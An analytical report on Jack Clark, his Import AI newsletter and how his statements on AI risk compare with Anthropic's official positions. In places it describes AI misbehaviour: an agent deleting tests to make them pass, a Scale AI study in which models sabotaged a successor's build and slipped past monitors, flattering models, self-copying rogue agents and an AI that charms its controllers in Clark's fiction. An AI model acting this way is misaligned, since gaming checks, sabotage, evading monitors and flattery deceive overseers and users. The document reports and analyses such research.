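# Jack Clark, Import AI and Anthropic's public statements on AI risk

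## Who is Jack Clark, and what is Import AI?

Jack Clark is a British former technology journalist and one of the seven founders of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. He ran its policy work for years, and since March 2026 he has been its head of public benefit. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter about AI research that he started in August 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed. Most issues end with a short science fiction story of his own.

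Clark also gives speeches. In one in October 2025, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Companies don't normally describe their products this way, which raises the question of whether he was speaking for himself or for Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes long essays about the same dangers under his own name, and the company publishes announcements, policies and test reports. If all of these agree with the newsletter, it is roughly a more colourful version of the company's view, but if they differ, it matters where and when.

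### From the newsroom to Anthropic

Clark studied English literature at the University of East Anglia, then worked as a freelance reporter and for the technology site ZDNet. He spent 19 months in San Francisco covering data systems and cloud networks for The Register, a trade publication, according to *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (Roush, 2016). Bloomberg hired him in August 2014 to write about Oracle, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Salesforce. By the time he left, he was covering Google and AI. On Import AI's page, he describes himself as having been "the world's only neural network reporter" at Bloomberg.

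Clark left Bloomberg in August 2016 to become strategy and communications director at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old. Barr (2025), his editor at Bloomberg, admits in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* that he told Clark this was a terrible idea. In Import AI's fourth issue, Clark (2016) wrote that the job "basically entails explaining AI to the world", including to journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time.

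Clark's work gradually shifted from explaining AI to policy. According to a biography prepared for an April 2018 hearing of the US House of Representatives (2018), he still had the communications title but focused on AI policy and strategy, and helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field. He later became OpenAI's policy director. He also testified to the House Science Committee on the social and ethical implications of AI, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he was a fellow. From 2021 to 2024 he sat on the committee that advises the US government on AI.

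Clark left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with Amodei and five others. He was its head of policy until 11 March 2026, when Anthropic founded the Anthropic Institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Clark leads the Institute as head of public benefit.

The Institute started with around 30 people, by the count in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three research teams that Anthropic already had:

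- The Frontier Red Team probes the limits of what models can do. In one project it had Claude search the code of the Firefox browser for security holes, then tested whether Claude could work out by itself how to exploit them.
- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in practice.
- Economic Research follows the effects on jobs and the wider economy.

In its launch post, Anthropic also said it planned work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. In the same post, it put Sarah Heck, formerly its head of external affairs, in charge of the public policy team. Clark therefore no longer runs the team that argues for Anthropic's positions on issues such as export controls and transparency rules. His job is now closer to the one he described in 2016, and he has a research staff. He still held it in November 2026, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei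 no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

Clark is still not independent of Anthropic, because the Institute is a unit of the company. According to the launch post, the Institute's main asset is information that only the builders of frontier systems have. The post promises that the Institute will report "candidly" on what it learns, but names no outside body to check whether it does.

### What an issue contains

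Clark published the first issue of *Import AI* on 1 August 2016, while he was still at Bloomberg. It is a handful of notes, each a few sentences long, on subjects like bias in language data and a trick for training neural networks faster (Clark, 2016). It has jokes but almost no analysis, and no fiction.

Ten years later the newsletter has a settled form, and *Import AI 482*, from November 2026, is typical. It has four research items and a story. The first item is about AscendGYM, a test built by a research institute in Shenzhen to measure how well AI agents can speed up kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a chip, for Huawei processors. The item opens with a headline and a one-line teaser. Clark then summarises what the researchers built and found (Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3), quoting them as he goes. The item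 ends with links to the paper and the software.

Clark gives most of his own opinions in a paragraph headed "Why this matters", just before the links. Here he argues that AI systems able to build themselves would have to improve the software that trains and runs them, so a tool like AscendGYM is an "essential ingredient" for China. He also notes that better software would narrow the gap between Chinese and Western chips, which bears on American export controls. The researchers he quotes are discussing kernel performance, and Clark himself makes the step from there to self-building AI.

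Clark draws broader conclusions from some items than from others. The second item covers a test from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which agents had to measure a material's thermal properties, using a simulator that might be physically wrong, and say how uncertain their answers were. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, which Clark takes as a further sign of "an era of AI-driven science". The third item is on Noeri, a start-up with $110 million that wants many small specialised models in place of a few giant ones. Here Clark mostly asks what would change if more organisations defined the frontier. The fourth describes a set of 105,263 samples for teaching drones to recognise other drones. He suspects that armies have little use for it, given the data the war in Ukraine must be producing, but says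 that he is "speculating wildly".

Claude models rank at or near the top in two of those four items, and Clark doesn't mention anywhere in the issue that he cofounded Anthropic, which makes them. The newsletter's own page does disclose this. He used to label his employer's news within the issues themselves. In December 2016 he broke from his usual format with an "OpenAI announcement", written as "we", and that month he also ran a section called "OpenAI bits&pieces". Readers can discount labelled news from an author's employer more easily than a benchmark result in which the author has a stake.

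The story comes last, under the heading Tech Tales. In issue 482's story, a law forbids machines to use anything they invent until people can explain it. The inventions have become so strange that specialists try to understand them by putting up enormous buildings to walk through. Inside the largest one yet, the narrator starts to suspect that the building is teaching its visitors to think like the machines. After the story, Clark lists what inspired it, starting with "The singularity which has already begun".

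He means this fairly literally. Two issues earlier, in *Import AI 480*, Clark defined the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results, and said he believes its early stages are under way. (The word more often means a point at which AI speeds up AI development so much that people can no longer predict what follows.) The story dramatizes Clark's definition. Quoting its narrator from 2033 as Clark's forecast would be a mistake, but Clark wrote the list of inspirations in his own voice, so it can fairly be attributed to him.

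Some issues also carry an essay, usually under the label "Import A-Idea". In *Import AI 410*, Clark wrote about people who go into AI policy because they literally believe the technology could end the world. In *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026), he wrote about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another. Occasionally an issue contains only an essay and the fiction. *Import AI 458*, for example, consists of a lecture Clark gave at Oxford in 2026 and a story about a singularity that goes well. Since the speeches and the newsletter are often the same text, it makes little sense to treat them as separate sources.

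Import AI is nominally weekly. Clark had sent 482 issues by November 2026, or about nine every ten weeks. The issues in the archive for summer 2025 came out on Mondays, and Clark gave several of them questions as subtitles, such as "Do machines lust?" and "Are you living as though the singularity is imminent?"

### How many people read it

The House biography of April 2018 put Import AI's readership at "more than ten thousand experts". By 2022, the OECD's *Jack Clark*, a conference biography, put it at more than 25,000. Clark gives 70,000 a week on a page of his personal site that dates from 2024 or later and still calls him head of policy. The highest figure, more than 100,000 a week, is in *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that uses his 2026 title.

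These sources are all biographies, which their subjects usually supply, and none includes a method for counting readers. The growth is believable, but the exact numbers deserve some caution. The pages after 2018 also use "people" instead of "experts", and it seems likely that the audience did broaden.

### Three terms

**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. A minor example is a coding agent that deletes a program's tests when asked to make the program pass them. Misuse is a different problem, in which the system does something harmful because a person wants it to. In issue 480, Clark sketched an extreme case of misalignment, an AI that runs on stolen computers and pays people to wear sensor gloves so that it can act in the physical world and learn from it. He added that he was not endorsing this future.

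**Situational awareness** refers to signs in a model's behaviour that it recognises what it is or that someone is testing it. For example, a model may write, halfway through a staged scenario, that the scenario looks like a test. The term does not imply consciousness. Situational awareness matters because test results would be nearly useless if a model behaved well only when it detected a test.

**Recursive self-improvement**, the "RSI" of Clark's headlines, means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same. For example, a model might devise a better training method, which produces a stronger model, which devises an even better method. A model that only helps engineers write code faster does not meet this definition, though it may be a step on the way, and much of the disagreement about timing is about how large that step is.

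### The three sets of texts

Clark's personal channels are Import AI, his speeches and his interviews. He signs the newsletter and is solely responsible for it. Its core readers follow AI research or AI policy, although he says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. His interviews reach a wider audience: Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) was for a libertarian magazine's audience, and Inskeep and Al-Waheidi's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) was for public radio listeners that September. Both headlines identify him by his company, so even in his personal channels the public sees Anthropic's name attached to him.

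Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, publishes long essays under his own name on his website, mainly for general readers and people in government. The two best known before the autumn of 2026 are *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, about the good that AI could do, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, about its dangers. The essays are personal in form, but the company relies on them. Anthropic's launch post, for example, referred readers to the first essay for the meaning of "extremely powerful AI".

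Official posts are what Anthropic publishes as a company, for customers, regulators, researchers and the public at once. They include system cards, which report a new model's tests and risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards a more capable model requires. They are usually unsigned and use "we", but Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) opens with a foreword by Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. She writes that the company has made significant progress toward its charter but that "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The foreword still counts as official because the company issued it. Clark's role creates a similar overlap, because the Institute he has led since March 2026 publishes as Anthropic. Its publications therefore count as official, while anything he signs himself belongs to his own channel.

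### What the comparison looks at

Five things, in every text:

1. The words for the system. Clark wrote in February 2026 of "synthetic minds" running social media accounts; the launch post a month later has "frontier AI systems".
2. Feelings stated in the first person. Clark remarks in issue 479 that "working in AI can be stressful" and that he reads about other horrors to relax. A company can hardly write that sentence, so a gap here may come from the kind of text as much as from any difference in belief.
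3. The evidence cited, and in particular whether a reader could look it up. Clark mostly links to published papers. Anthropic can also draw on internal results that outsiders cannot check.
4. Any probability or date. "In the next two years", from the launch post, is a commitment that someone can later hold against its author. "Soon" is not.
5. The remedy asked for, whether that is more testing, disclosure, legislation or a slower pace, and who would have to act.

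This report is based on a close reading of texts chosen because they deal with risk or the speed of progress. It does not include a statistical analysis, such as word counts, of the 482 issues of Import AI. Dated quotations can show that Clark used a phrase, and whether Amodei or Anthropic used it in a text from around the same time, but not how often Clark talks that way. The selection also leans toward his more dramatic passages, because an ordinary issue mostly covers technical topics such as kernels and drone datasets.

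## What has Import AI said about risk since 2016?

Clark's early writing about risk was mostly about what criminals, companies and governments would do with AI. By late 2026, much more of it was about what AI systems might do on their own. But he already had first-hand experience of misalignment in 2016, and he has never stopped writing about politics.

### The OpenAI years, 2016 to 2020

The big event for Clark in these years was OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, a language model. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and GPT-2 did this well enough to write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a blog post about where the technology might lead and at first released only a smaller version of the model, which was very unusual at the time.

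Five years later, Clark (2024) quotes the post's predictions in *Import AI 375*. The post listed useful applications, such as writing assistants and better translation, and malicious ones: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The malicious applications are all forms of misuse, in which a person who wants to do harm uses the model to produce text. None involves a model with aims of its own.

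The release was very unpopular. Clark recalls that some people took it for strange marketing, others for a betrayal of academic norms, and others for the work of young people who didn't understand the world they were making claims about.

Clark's 2024 recollection is weaker evidence than a 2019 issue of Import AI would be, and the GPT-2 post was a statement from OpenAI as a whole. It also seems that misuse wasn't his only concern. Clark recalls in *Import AI 431* that he and Amodei published a post at OpenAI in December 2016 about a game-playing agent that kept circling for points and never finished its boat race. Issue 123 of the newsletter, from the same period, covered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas for controlling dangerous technology worldwide. Clark later described Bostrom's proposal as a kind of global authoritarian government.

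### Anthropic's first two years

In *12 posts tagged “jack-clark”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes two passages Clark wrote in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In the first, from October, Clark predicts that everyone will soon be able to generate their own text, video and music, and so live in made-to-order fantasies. He thinks people will enjoy this, and that it will make them lose "any sense of a shared reality".

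In the November passage, Clark argues that engineers can't simply remove the biases models pick up from their training data, because people disagree about which biases are correct. He expected "endless political battles" over this, and he expected companies to sell the same model with different biases in different markets.

In both passages, the technology works as its makers intended, and the trouble comes from its effect on society. Two passages chosen by one blogger can't show what Clark left out of two years of newsletters. But a third passage that Willison quotes, from February 2023, suggests that Clark's alarm didn't grow steadily. Writing about a music-generating model, Clark sounded frustrated by companies' caution. He complained that "the 21st century is being delayed" and said companies were building incredible things but keeping them locked up in data centres because the questions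 they raised seemed too big to risk tackling.

### GPT-4 as a political artefact

OpenAI announced GPT-4 the following month. Clark rarely covered OpenAI's releases, partly because he used to work there, but he covered this one in *Import AI 321*. He found the model more interesting as "a political artifact" than as a technical one (Clark, 2023).

Clark's argument starts from who controls GPT-4. The model could do a great deal of knowledge work, and a single private company held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and rented out access on its own terms. Clark expected GPT-4 to affect the economy and change society, as ChatGPT had already changed education. He therefore thought people should compare it to an oil refinery at the start of the oil age, not to an ordinary software subscription. The oil companies' power eventually provoked a political reaction, including antitrust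 law, and he expected something similar for AI.

He also wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", meaning that it could do things nobody had yet discovered. If OpenAI didn't know everything the model could do, it couldn't know all the ways people might misuse it.

The next item covered an essay by James Phillips, a former adviser to the British prime minister, who wanted the state to build its own advanced AI. Phillips calculated that one laboratory in California was using at least 25 times the computing power available to the entire UK state. His two worries were the loss of democratic control and the threat that AI agents as capable as people might pose to human existence. Clark quoted both, but his "Why this matters" paragraph, headed "twilight of democracy", discussed only the first. He was puzzled that governments were "seemingly standing by" while a few companies developed hard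 political power. In his reading of history, that ends in either a messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state. He had disclosed his past at OpenAI earlier in the issue, but he didn't mention that Anthropic was one of the companies he was describing.

A third item, by contrast, described how Stanford researchers had trained a Facebook model on answers from one of OpenAI's models, at a total cost of about $600. The resulting model performed about as well as OpenAI's in their comparison, winning 90 matchups to 89. OpenAI's terms of service forbade using such copies to compete with it commercially, but Clark pointed out that criminal organisations don't care about terms of service.

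In a single issue, Clark worried both that too few people controlled these models and that too many people could copy them. He didn't try to reconcile the two concerns, which is hard to do because restricting access to models leaves power with the companies that own them, while releasing them openly makes misuse easier.

### "Policy is a ratchet"

By June 2024, governments were discussing licences for AI developers, and some activists wanted a worldwide halt. Clark marked the fifth anniversary of GPT-2 with a long essay on what OpenAI had got right and wrong. It is the most self-critical thing he has written about risk.

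He found that all of the predicted misuses had happened. But they had mostly happened years later, with much better models, and they had done less damage than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models so far was churning out low-grade text to make money online, which wasn't on the list. He gave several reasons for the errors:

- He and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do, although very few organisations in the world had OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse only became common once the tools were extremely easy to use.
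- They hadn't tested most of their claims. They did compare machine-written news with real news, but they had no experiment behind the warning about impersonation.
- Holding the model back made other people want to build it. Clark suspects that fewer groups would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, though nobody can check that.
- Costs collapsed. By his rough arithmetic, training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. Willison, writing about the essay, put the later figure at around $20.

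Clark concluded that people can often tell what a technology will make possible, but are bad at judging when that will happen and how much harm the technology will do. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a law on a forecast.

Building on this, he argued that the more frightening the risk behind a proposal, the more power the proposal tends to give a regulator. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote. Governments are reluctant to give power back, so they would keep at least what they were given even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. He therefore preferred a few measures that would be good in any future to a large bet on one future.

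Clark increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make it harder to deploy large open-source models, shut down AI development worldwide for a time, and create new bureaucracies that would stand between developers and deployment. He also objected to using the word "safety" to justify oversight without quantifying the risks. He argued that people who think they are fighting for the survival of the species tend not to notice how unpopular their ideas are, or that they are creating an opposing army "that seeks to fight for its rights".

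The argument has some gaps. His one example of a harmful regulator is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he thinks discouraged the building of reactors. That shows a regulator slowing an industry down, not a government refusing to hand back power. The point about costs also only holds for older models. GPT-2 became cheap to copy, but the newest systems were getting more expensive, and Clark had compared AI start-ups to capital-intensive factories in March 2023. A government could fail to control older models and still control the newest ones. And if nobody can predict when these risks will arrive, a cautious government may act too late as easily as too early.

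Clark saw at least part of this. He wrote that if his community was right about where the technology was going, "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary, and that he wasn't sure anyone had worked out the cost. The essay therefore argues against early regulation based on confident forecasts, but leaves room for regulation later. It firmly endorses one proposal from the 2019 post, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He had pushed for this for years, including through more funding for NIST, the US standards agency.

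Clark's support for monitoring also helps explain why he complained in 2023 that governments were standing by, yet warned in 2024 against giving them power. He wanted governments to know much more about AI before they took much more control of it. Otherwise, he warned in a passage quoted on the blog timboucher.ca, companies would capture their regulators and carry out "a quiet and dull transfer of power". This is the same worry as the ratchet, applied to companies like his own instead of the state.

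Given Anthropic's interests, Clark's opposition to licences in the essay can be read in two ways. Licences are the rule most likely to burden small rivals, so opposing them counts against the idea that he wanted regulation to hurt them. But Anthropic would need a licence itself, which gives it an obvious reason to dislike them.

Clark took the possibility of misalignment seriously in the same issue. He reviewed an essay by Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who argued that fears of AI destroying humanity rest on fallacies. Mueller thought that machines don't evolve, that people would notice problems and correct them, and that a program without a body can't threaten anyone. Clark replied that people were already updating models after training and that an AI system might decide to do the same to itself. He added that people might not be able to correct problems in time if systems improved themselves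 at machine speed, and that a system could copy itself across many data centres. He wrote that nothing about the technology forbids this, but he gave no probability.

### Scaling and the wall

In issue 395 of Import AI, dated 23 December 2024, Clark wrote that everyone who said scaling was hitting a wall "is wrong". Press reports in late 2024 had suggested that AI progress was slowing because making models bigger no longer improved them as much.

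His evidence was o3, a model OpenAI had just announced. It worked through a problem at length before answering, and using more computation at this stage could improve the answer. It scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the previous best was 2%. Clark conceded that the reports were true "in a very narrow sense", since larger models had been gaining less on hard tests. But he expected companies to combine training larger models with using more computation to answer each question. He predicted that progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024, and added that "basically no one is pricing in" how drastic it would be.

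He also mentioned o3's main drawback, which was that its costs were high and hard to predict because the best-scoring version used 170 times as much computation as the low-scoring one. Most of the figures came from OpenAI's announcement, and he supported his point about speed with a tweet from an OpenAI employee.

The comments were about o3, a competitor's model, so they weren't an advertisement for Claude, but every AI company that is raising money benefits when people believe that progress will continue. The Decoder attributed the comments to an "Anthropic co-founder", which is how most people who don't read the newsletter would have seen them. Willison, responding to a different prediction of Clark's in March 2025, wrote that he tends to ignore this kind of talk from AI companies but takes Clark more seriously because of his newsletter. Clark's decade of summarising other people's papers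 therefore lends credibility to forecasts that aren't in those papers.

### What the 2025 and 2026 issues cover

In April 2025, Clark wrote about a Google DeepMind safety paper by imagining Ford publishing a similar one. Ford lists "Car as an adversary" among its long-term research problems and, when asked to explain, says it can't rule out that a car might decide to run over crowds of people. The joke is about how calmly AI companies discuss things that would be astonishing in any other industry, and it applies equally to Anthropic.

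Misalignment was by then a regular subject, though far from the main one. The title of issue 425, from August 2025, includes "subtle misalignment". In spring 2026, one title included "ten views on gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their future bit by bit, and a title the following week mentioned the automation of alignment research. Of the ten titles for issues 424 to 428 and 450 to 454, only these three name alignment or loss of control, while the others include subjects such as ivory smuggling and a robot drummer.

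Titles name only a few of an issue's items, so it helps to look at whole issues, such as 410 (April 2025), 431 (October 2025), 458 (May 2026) and 480 to 482 (November 2026). Two of these six cover misalignment research, both times by researchers outside Anthropic.

The item in issue 431 covers sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people they are right. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. People who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel, and they also rated its answers as better. In "Why this matters", Clark concluded that AI must be "constructively critical", or systems with billions of users will push people into more extreme positions. Sycophancy counts as misalignment only in the broad sense, since there is no suggestion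 that the models have a hidden goal.

Issue 481 describes a test much closer to what people usually fear. Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, gave models a routine job in building their successor, along with a secret task that would sabotage it. Clark reports that the models succeeded at the sabotage in 48% of 374 attempts, and that the automated monitors missed some of it. He concluded that AI systems are capable of dangerous actions while building their successors. He was right to limit the conclusion to capability, because the researchers had told the models to commit the sabotage. The test measured whether they could get away with it, not whether they would ever choose to do it. Clark says plainly that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was one of the two models most successful at the sabotage.

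The other four issues contain no research on misalignment. In issue 480, Clark brought the subject up himself while writing about a sensor glove, and in issue 410 it appears in the fiction. Issue 458 has no research items, only a lecture and a story. Two out of six is a poor guide to how often he covers the subject, partly because three of the issues are consecutive and two of the others were built around speeches.

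Misuse remained a prominent topic. Issue 410 covered a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Clark thought that "we should be sweating nervously". Six months later, he wrote about a study in which AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins got past the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Clark expected that someone would eventually have to build the biggest AI model in the world and use it to check every order, because defenders may need more powerful AI than attackers have.

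The idea of one dominant model guarding the world's DNA supply is hard to reconcile with what Clark had been writing about power. In December 2024, he welcomed DeMo, a method that cuts the data computers must exchange during training by a factor of about 20. This would let groups of people train a model together on machines far apart, without a giant data centre, and he saw it as a counterweight to the biggest companies. He then tracked the size of models trained this way. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, reported a training run for a model with 32 billion parameters, about when he had predicted one, and forecast a model of 70 to 100 billion by December 2025. In November 2026, he noted that the largest so far had 72 billion, a model he had covered in issue 449 in early 2026. His forecast was roughly right, though perhaps a few months early. He hasn't explained how one dominant model would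 fit with using widely shared models as a check on corporate power.

State power worried him too. Clark, in *Import AI 419*, introduced a Chinese dataset for tracking pedestrians with the line "Turnkey authoritarianism via AI".

Clark's tone toward people who fear extinction had softened since the GPT-2 essay. In issue 410, he imagined a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war, a trade crisis and several terrorist plots. An earnest young person with a PhD arrives and says that "something akin to god" is two years away. The policymaker could restrict chip exports, set up a research institute, negotiate voluntary promises or pass a law. Each option takes money or political capital and angers somebody. If the policymaker does all four, the young person says thank you, but that was the minimum. In 2024, Clark had accused such people of failing to see the drawbacks of their ideas.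 In issue 410, he still thought they often didn't realise how crazy they sounded, but he had more sympathy for their difficult position.

### What the stories add

The story in issue 410, "The Cockroach Killers of the Cyber Domain", is about AI going wrong in a mundane way. In 2028, a contractor tells a magazine how he clears unwanted AI agents out of company networks. The agents rename their files, move around and copy themselves, so he seals off the network, hunts them down and closes the holes. Sometimes the problem started because the company gave its own agent-making system too many tools, and something malicious from outside took it over. In his notes, Clark says we should expect some small agents to be like "crappy digital malware", annoying enough to remove but not dangerous enough for extreme measures.

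A version of this existed a year or so later. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs on their chips while it works out how to infect more. Researchers built it deliberately, so it isn't an example of a model becoming misaligned. The story is still useful because it describes one of the many possibilities between "AI is just a tool" and "AI kills everyone", in which an ordinary tradesman has a van and a list of clients. Most research papers on misalignment don't describe what daily life with the problem would be like.

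In "Reach out across space and love", from December 2024, the narrator is a superintelligence that compares itself to a ghost trying to contact the living. During training, it produces odd outputs to say hello, and researchers write papers calling them "misalignment" and find ways to suppress them. Later it stops partway through filling in a form to look at pictures of landmarks, and people record that it got distracted. Clark explains in his notes that a version of Claude that could operate a computer really did sometimes stop its task to look at photographs of national parks.

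The story most obviously depicts safety researchers silencing a mind, but its narrator also admits that it chose to be endearing because it had read that ghosts and aliens do better with whimsy than with shock. It talks to lonely people about their problems and hopes that each of them will come to believe "something is there". That could be love, or a machine that has learned how to charm the people who are supposed to control it. Clark leaves this open, as he can in fiction. In a research summary, he would have to give the evidence for an inner life. If Anthropic published the same idea, readers would reasonably take it as a claim about Claude.

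In "As I Lay Dreaming", from May 2026, Clark tries to imagine a singularity that goes well, and most of the story has no AI in it. A couple's young daughter is dying of an illness no one can cure. Her father carries her into a clinic that can suspend her life but doesn't yet know how to wake her. He says goodbye and briefly imagines running away with her, or running into traffic. The family carries on without her for years, and Clark describes in a few sentences how machines transform science in the meantime. An "overmind" then sends the parents a treatment plan and asks whether they consent. They do, and she wakes up cured and laughs at how old they look.

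The story is less cheerful than it first seems. The family "escaped the worst of the change", which means that other people didn't. There were wars elsewhere, and financial upheavals that the parents got through without losing their home. Nobody in the story has any say in how the machines run things, except on the one question about consent. The parents never get back the years they missed with their daughter, and her little brother is now a young man.

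The story gives a reason for building AI that Clark could hardly put in a research item. In his lecture in the same issue, he makes the general case that AI could greatly speed up science, and also says there are plausible ways it could kill everyone. Readers can weigh those two claims calmly, which is harder to do with a story about a father holding his daughter's hand. In his notes, Clark mentions becoming a parent and having visions of his own children while travelling, so the emotion is probably his. The story isn't evidence for building AI, since Clark decided that the cure would work, but it explains why someone frightened of AI might still want it to arrive soon.

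### Did the alarm grow, or did it move?

Clark's language about the pace of progress got stronger from late 2024 onward. In December 2024, he said that progress would be faster the next year. In April 2025, he read a forecast of electricity demand as a sign that "the world is preparing for the singularity", and in November 2026 he wrote that we are in it. Before late 2024, his language did not get steadily stronger. In early 2023, he complained that companies were too timid to release their work, and in mid-2024 he thought that his own warnings about GPT-2 had been overconfident.

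On misalignment, the bigger change is in who Clark imagines causing the harm. In 2019, he and his colleagues asked what an evil OpenAI would do with a technology. In issue 480, he says he has begun to read research papers by asking "how would an AI use this". His criticism of the 2019 question is that he imagined an opponent with the same skills and resources as his own, and so misjudged when the harm would come and what form it would take. That criticism also applies to the new question, because an AI with goals in the physical world is an even less familiar opponent.

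Some of this shift may come from changes in the research Clark was summarising. By 2026, companies and government institutes were testing whether models could sabotage their developers, and a newsletter about AI papers would have covered those tests even if Clark's opinions had stayed the same.

Clark may also have decided to be more open. In a passage that Willison quotes from March 2025, he announced that "myself and @AnthropicAI will be more forthright" that year about their views, especially on how fast powerful AI was coming. Some of his apparently growing alarm after that date could therefore be an opinion he already held but had stated more quietly. He made the announcement for both himself and the company, so the blunter tone wasn't purely a personal choice, at least on this subject.

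## What did the "appropriate fear" speech argue?

Seven months after promising to be more forthright, Clark gave his best-known speech. It closed The Curve, a conference about the future of AI held from 3 to 5 October 2025 at Lighthaven in Berkeley, California. The organisers had planned for 250 people, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). Eli Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* puts attendance at about 350, including laboratory leaders, safety activists, lobbyists, political advisers and journalists. Clark assumed that most of them already agreed with him about the pace of progress. He said AI would go further than anyone expected, except perhaps the people in the room.

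Clark published the text on 13 October as issue 431 of Import AI, with a new preface. The question session had turned to whether his argument needed AI systems to be sentient. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) replies that it doesn't. A model might be self-aware, or it might be doing some "odd larping" (live-action role-play) of a person, and his feelings and policy ideas would be the same either way. He is scared because something very complicated is happening inside these systems that their makers can't fully explain or predict. If he means this, no step in the speech should rely on a machine having an inner life, though one comes close to doing so.

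### Creatures and piles of clothes

As a child, Clark saw shapes in his dark bedroom and feared they were creatures that wanted to hurt him. When he turned on the light, they were a pile of clothes, a bookshelf or a lampshade. The speech compares humanity to that child, except that the light now shows real creatures, which are today's AI systems and future ones. Clark says many people would rather believe the creatures are a pile of clothes, and want to turn the light off and go back to sleep.

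He adds that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. He doesn't name them. Pariser reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others were launching a $100 million political fund to oppose AI regulation, and Clark may have had them in mind.

When Clark calls AI a "creature" and not a machine, he is making three claims:

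- Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the right starting conditions, and something comes out that is more complex than anything they could have planned.
- Nobody fully understands the result. Developers have to run tests on each larger system to find out what it can do.
- It is dangerous to treat such a system as a mere tool. "You are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real", he tells the audience.

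Few people in the field would dispute that developers grow these systems and only partly understand them, but this doesn't show that AI is more than a tool. Yeast is also grown and complicated, and brewers used it as a tool for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Clark needs a further reason to think that AI is different, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, and he only raises that later in the speech.

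The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* sets out the best-known version of the opposing view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. Its authors don't find it accurate or useful to think of AI as a humanlike intelligence. According to Pariser, one of them, Sayash Kapoor, agreed in a session at The Curve with the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway progress, that AI might advance very quickly in the short term. They disagreed about whether AI would soon start improving itself.

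Clark's fairy tale has no role for someone like Kapoor, who expects fast progress, has looked at AI, and thinks it is a tool. By describing doubters as people who want to go back to sleep, Clark avoids answering him.

The image also changes partway through. After mentioning Anthropic's newest model, Clark says the pile of clothes is starting to move and that, staring at it in the dark, he is "sure it is coming to life". The child in the opening also stared into the dark and was mistaken about what was there. Clark probably didn't intend the parallel, but it's a reasonable description of how ambiguous his evidence was.

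### Why Clark calls himself an optimist

Clark uses "optimist" to mean someone who thinks that people can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks), perhaps soon, and that it will be powerful and confusing. He uses "technology pessimist" for someone who thinks AGI is impossible. An optimist in this sense doesn't have to expect good results, and could believe that AGI will kill everyone next year.

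Clark bases his case on his own career. In 2012, researchers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training a neural network with more data and computing power than anyone had used before. AlphaGo then beat the world's best Go player after playing the equivalent of thousands of years of games. At OpenAI, Clark watched colleagues use more and more computation to train language models, which kept improving about as predicted. He remembers walking around the office with Amodei, feeling that they could see what was coming and being a little frightened. Over the years he has often phoned Amodei to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right".

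Clark says he is sceptical by temperament, but that after a decade of this he has to "admit defeat". He sees no technical obstacles ahead, as long as AI gets the resources it needs. He also says that tens of billions of dollars were going into AI training infrastructure that year, and that hundreds of billions would follow the next.

The track record is good evidence that betting against scale has been a mistake. It's weaker evidence that no obstacle lies between here and AGI, since people often can't see one until they reach it. The spending shows that AI companies believe the forecast, but it also gives them a strong reason to keep repeating it. Pariser found that the laboratories at the conference generally held the no-obstacles view, and called it "a bit maximalist".

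He also describes a talk there by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, who argued that AI might stay "jagged", good at some tasks and bad at others that seem equally hard. An AI system's work is easier to check in some fields than in others. Many jobs depend on context that is hard to put into words, and some involve opponents who adapt. Toner's argument is compatible with everything Clark says about the last ten years, but it challenges his assumption that more of the same gains will add up to general intelligence.

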